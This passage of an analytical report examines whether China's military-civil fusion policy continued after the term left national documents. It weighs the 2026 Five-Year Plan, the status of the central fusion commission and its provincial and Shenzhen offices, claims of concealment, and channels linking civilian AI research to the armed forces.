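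The change of verb bears on Stone and Singer's suggestion that fusion had entered a new phase. According to the Pentagon, three scholars at the military's National Defense University wrote in December 2017 that China should first establish the basic patterns of deep fusion and could then move on to the integrated system. "Consolidate and enhance" would fit if China had reached that second stage, but the Pentagon could not tell whether China's leaders believed it had. Ding and Tang concluded nearly the opposite, that Xi stressed the distant goal because fusion was behind schedule and needed more time.

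The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025) states that fusion "has been subsumed within a larger concept", the integrated national strategic system and capabilities. This fits Cheung's diagram better than the word "successor" does, since a policy can continue inside a larger one. The report still uses "military-civil fusion" for current practice. In artificial intelligence, for example, it lists conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks through which the armed forces obtain help from universities and companies. This is evidence that the old methods survived the change of name, though it does not establish that they grew.

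### Old aims and "green channels"

The newest plan offers little evidence that the policy has become bolder. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, compared the defence sections of the last three plans and found few bolder measures. The passages that became chapter 56 "largely repeat earlier language". Tang identifies some items that no previous plan under Xi had contained, including the submission of military requirements, joint planning by the armed forces and local governments, the protection of critical targets and the green channels. Joint planning was new to the Five-Year Plans, but the 2022 congress report had already called for it.

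The green channels matter most for judging fusion because they concern spin-on. A fast track is an exception to normal procedure, and the government would have less need of one if private firms could get through the normal procedure easily. Tang therefore takes the channels as a hint of "persistent obstacles". This argument depends on the word "green", which is missing from the English translation by EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* refers only to improving "the channel" by which the military adopts civilian technology, so its readers would not suspect a problem with the ordinary route. The Chinese verb, 健全, also implies that such channels already existed and did not work well enough.

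Reports from the Chinese military press also suggest that the policy was failing. Liberation Army Daily warned in March 2019 that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions. Six years later, Tang notes, officials were still trying to simplify the certificates that firms need for military work. The plan's wording alone would be weak evidence of failure, since governments also repeat aims they are meeting, but together with these reports it is fairly convincing.

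The 13th Five-Year Plan promised demonstration zones where fusion reforms could be tested, and the government approved a list in early 2018 but never published it. According to Ding and Tang, more than 20 local governments applied and only Guzhenkou, a naval port area in Shandong, reportedly succeeded. The government did not explain its choice, but Ding and Tang infer that Guzhenkou beat stronger candidates because it had begun to develop its defence industry only in 2008 and had fewer vested interests to overcome. Zhongguancun in Beijing had a rich technology industry, but its officials and companies made their money from civilian customers and had little reason to turn towards the military. Mianyang in Sichuan had important weapons institutes, some of which held the same bureaucratic rank as the city government that was supposed to reform them. Ding and Tang expected "old wine in new bottles",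 with Xi promoting Guzhenkou as a model under the new wording.

Tang consistently calls chapter 56 the section on "military-civil fusion", though the term does not appear in the chapter. The label is a reasonable description of the contents, since most of the tasks come from fusion, but it is not the plan's wording, and a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the term had returned to the Five-Year Plan after ten years. The term's absence does not mean that Beijing had abandoned the policy. Between the plans of 2016 and 2026, the name changed completely but the tasks changed little, and private firms still found it hard to sell to the military.

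Tang nevertheless expects stricter enforcement this time and thinks that full implementation could bring a significant leap in military power. Tang points to regulations issued since the start of 2026 and backed by purges of senior officers. But the measures Tang cites for the governance and fusion sections cover the supervision of military fuel supplies, party discipline in the armed forces, and litigation involving military and local prosecutors. These have little to do with a private company's chances of winning a defence contract.

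## What became of the commission and its local offices

The commission that Xi founded in 2017 still has "military-civil fusion" in its Chinese name, and the party is not known to have announced that it was closing or renaming it. But the commission now rarely appears in the news. The evidence that it still exists comes from scattered references to its officials, an article by a military scholar and the local offices under it, at least one of which published a budget for 2026.

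### The public record

| Item | What is known |
|---|---|
| Chinese name | 中央军民融合发展委员会, as in 2017 |
| Chair | Xi Jinping since 2017, with no known change |
| Last full meeting in the news | 15 October 2018 |
| Deputy heads | Known for 2017 and 2018; no official list known since Li Qiang became premier in March 2023 |
| Office | A secretariat, three bureaus (strategic planning, coordination, and policy and regulation) and a promotion centre |
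| Official in charge of daily work | Jin Zhuanglong from 2017, Lei Fanpei from July 2022, Shao Xinyu by April 2025 |
| Decisions since 2018 | None known |

Online reference entries on the commission need checking. One dates it to February 2014, when the party founded a different body, its leading group on cybersecurity. Some lists name Li Qiang and Wang Huning, another member of the Standing Committee, as the current deputy heads. That is plausible for Li, because the premier at the time was one of the first deputies. But the lists are based on news reports from 2017 and 2018, long before Li became premier.

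The commission's office is slightly better documented. The official who runs it day to day holds ministerial rank, and the party kept filling the post after the main public documents had dropped the term "military-civil fusion". The later names come from incidental sources. A state airline's account of the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 mentions Yin Weijun, a deputy head, and state television's coverage of a conference on neighbouring countries in April 2025 mentions Shao. Both are later than the most recent references to the central office that Martinson cites, which date from 2022.

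State media reported at least three full meetings of the commission between June 2017 and October 2018, and apparently none since. The commission may have stopped meeting, or it may have continued without press coverage. A news agency could hardly report a meeting without printing the commission's name, which contains "military-civil fusion," the phrase that official texts were starting to avoid.

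### The party charter

The party charter never dropped the term "military-civil fusion". Erik Quam, who directs a China research group at the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, points out in *Comprehensive National Power Part 2* (2025) that the 2022 party congress amended other parts of the charter but kept fusion in its list of seven strategies.

The party charter still includes military-civil fusion and outranks every document that dropped the term, so the party has not formally abandoned the strategy. The charter is weaker evidence that anyone is acting on it. The drafters had reasons to keep the entry even if the policy had lapsed, because deleting it would have attracted attention and removed a strategy that Xi had added only five years earlier. The charter is also public, so if the party was trying to hide fusion, it did not do so thoroughly.

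Quam also writes that the strategy began to reappear in party documents in 2024, as foreign pressure eased, but gives no example. That may be true of lower-level documents, but the Five-Year Plan outline of March 2026 still omitted the term.

### Martinson's case for concealment

Martinson argued in 2026 that China had answered criticism of fusion "with concealment, not change". Part of the evidence is a speech Xi gave to the Politburo in July 2013 about making China a maritime power. Xinhua published only a summary, but staff at Xiamen University later put the full speech online by mistake. The full text included a call to modernise the navy faster, which the summary had left out. The example shows that propaganda officials do remove military content from texts meant for the public, but not that they did so with fusion. For that, Martinson relies on evidence from the provinces.

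The strongest evidence that the central commission survives is that the provincial fusion commissions still exist. Shandong's had a working office in 2025, Hainan also has one, and Fujian's government website lists another among the province's party and government bodies. Kania (2023) told Congress's US-China commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* that every province had copied the central structure and that even cities had set up their own bodies. Local party commissions usually mirror a central one, and the provinces would be unlikely to maintain theirs for years if Beijing had closed the central commission.

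The 2026 budget of the fusion office in Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, lists the office's first two duties as running the daily business of the city's fusion commission and coordinating fusion across the city (中共深圳市委军民融合发展委员会办公室, 2026). The office also serves as the city's defence industry, mobilisation and civil air defence offices, and it handles militia work in municipal departments. It has five divisions, and a separate "fusion development centre" has four.

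The separate centre is stronger evidence that fusion work continued than the office's survival, because a city would need staff for mobilisation and air-raid shelters even if fusion had stopped. The office's combination of duties also resembles the 2026 plan's chapter on the integrated system, which covers both defence industry and mobilisation. Shenzhen published all this under the old name, which suggests that Beijing was avoiding the term mainly in national documents and had not banned it.

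Provincial planning documents offer some evidence of deliberate editing. Shandong's outline for 2016–2020 had a section on fusion. Its outline for 2021–2025 uses the term only once, in the name of a demonstration zone in Qingdao, probably Guzhenkou. Guangdong's outline of January 2021 has nothing substantial on fusion in its main text, but an appendix shows that the province intended to issue a separate five-year plan for the "deep development" of fusion. No such plan has become public. Martinson infers that other provinces wrote similar plans and that a national one "almost certainly" exists.

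The appendix shows only what Guangdong intended in early 2021, and the province may never have finished the plan. Provincial plans often follow national ones, so a national fusion plan is likely, but it would take a reference from Beijing or from several provinces to confirm it. Secrecy about such plans also began before the term disappeared. Kania notes that the authorities reportedly adopted an outline of the fusion strategy in 2018, when officials still used the term freely, and never released it in full.

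The renamed laboratory in Qingdao is the clearest case of concealment. In 2016 the city's national marine laboratory and the navy's Submarine Academy founded a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF" under Rear Admiral Da Lianglong. Its researchers fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors to help hunt submarines. According to Martinson, it is now called the Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology and still uses civilian staff and resources for naval projects. The case does not show who ordered the change of name. A laboratory that depends on foreign equipment or partners would have its own reasons to drop a label that could bring sanctions, just as the listed companies had when they disguised their state investor.

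Martinson's last example is a staff position at the Institute of Deep-Sea Science and Engineering in Hainan, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with responsibility for "work related to military-civil fusion and protecting classified information". The institute operates submersibles from the South China Sea to the Arctic. The position shows that the institute does enough military work to need someone to manage it. Martinson suggests that the institute may also carry out operations for the armed forces, but a job description is not enough to establish that. The example also does not fit well with the idea of a cover-up, because the institute left the term where a foreign researcher could find it.

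These cases are good evidence that fusion continued after 2020, but weaker evidence that Beijing directed a single national effort to hide it. All the places are on the coast, and both research bodies study the sea, a field in which civilian science has obvious naval uses. The cases don't cover inland centres of the arms industry such as Sichuan and Shaanxi, or show how much military work the provincial offices arrange. The claim of a national effort depends mostly on the uniform party structure. A count of fusion offices in all the provinces, with their budgets, would test that claim much better than more examples of renamed laboratories.

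### Links in artificial intelligence

Civilian research on artificial intelligence (AI) also reaches the armed forces through channels that do not need the commission, such as the conferences, funds, laboratories and parks listed in the Department of Defense's 2025 report. Kania describes a centre for AI and fusion that Tianjin's local government set up, with links to the National Supercomputing Center and a partnership with the Academy of Military Sciences. In 2017 the military opened a small unit in Shenzhen, apparently modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to find commercial technology and adapt it quickly. The unit later added branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi, and its projects have included drone swarms. Kania found the results of such partnerships hard to judge. In its report, the Pentagon considered the AI features of the military systems shown at Zhuhai in 2024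 either modest or still aspirations. Local governments and military bodies run these schemes, so they could continue even if Xi's commission never met.

### A wider task, a shared one or a smaller one?

In a May 2023 article that Cheung quotes, He Kun, a fusion specialist at the military's National Defense University, credits the commission with the "top-level design, overall layout, coordination, promotion, and supervision" of the integrated national strategic system and capabilities. Under the scholars' broadest definition of that system, this would be a much wider task than the one the commission received in 2017.

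He Kun's description is valuable because few Chinese writers discuss the commission by name and because it appeared well after the change of wording. But it is one scholar's account, and the party has published no decision enlarging the commission's powers. It is hard to believe that a body built to join the military and civilian sides now supervises policy on villages or banks. He Kun's account is more convincing if the system means the narrower set of tasks in the Five-Year Plan, most of which came from fusion and already belonged to the commission.

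The party did give some of those tasks to another body. In March 2023 it published a plan to reorganise party and state institutions, which CSET translated as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). The plan created a Central Science and Technology Commission to decide on national research strategy, choose major projects and direct the national laboratories. The new commission was also to coordinate the integration of military and civilian science and technology. A restructured Ministry of Science and Technology became its executive body.

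This was an important part of what fusion covered. Cheung expects the two commissions to lead together, which seems the best reading of the evidence. The plan's section on party bodies abolishes four older science policy groups by name and moves their work to the new commission. It does not abolish the fusion commission, though that section was the obvious place to do so. That leaves the fusion commission with infrastructure, standards, mobilisation and much of the defence industry, while the new commission has the stronger claim to research.

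There are also signs that the commission lost influence, one of which predates the new wording. In 2017 its office absorbed the department of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, that coordinated economic development with defence. In early 2019 the planning agency set up a department with that job again. Routine coordination may have been too much for a small party body, or the government may have wanted the work back. Either way, the commission no longer handled this coordination alone. Kania lists many other bodies with a share in fusion, including a department of the industry ministry, the defence industry regulator and a bureau under the Central Military Commission, but could not tell how well they coordinated. The Department of Defense still called Xi's commission the policy's "main implementation body" in 2025, but it was referring to the commission's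 creation in 2017 and cited no later action by it.

The most recent high-level text on the question is the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee that dealt with reform. Item 56, in Xinhua's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), orders better "working mechanisms" for the integrated system and calls for the party to refine its arrangements for "military-related decision-making, deliberation, and coordination". Xinhua described the fusion commission in nearly the same words when the party founded it. But the item does not name the commission, and the description would also fit other bodies, such as those for mobilisation and for border and coastal defence.

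The Pentagon saw this part of the decision as an attempt to spur fusion, but noted that the text gave no details or timetable. Much of the item reappeared in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, including the submission of military requirements. In *Deepening Cross-Military Reform*, Chinese military commentator Zhong Xin writes that the party had already built a leadership system to coordinate the economy with defence, and that the next step was to improve how it worked.

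This account makes a plan to abolish the commission unlikely, but it is unflattering about the commission's record. Zhong writes that the remaining problems are mainly in coordination between military and local authorities, and Huang and Ma made a similar complaint in 2019. The commission's main purpose was to bring those authorities together.
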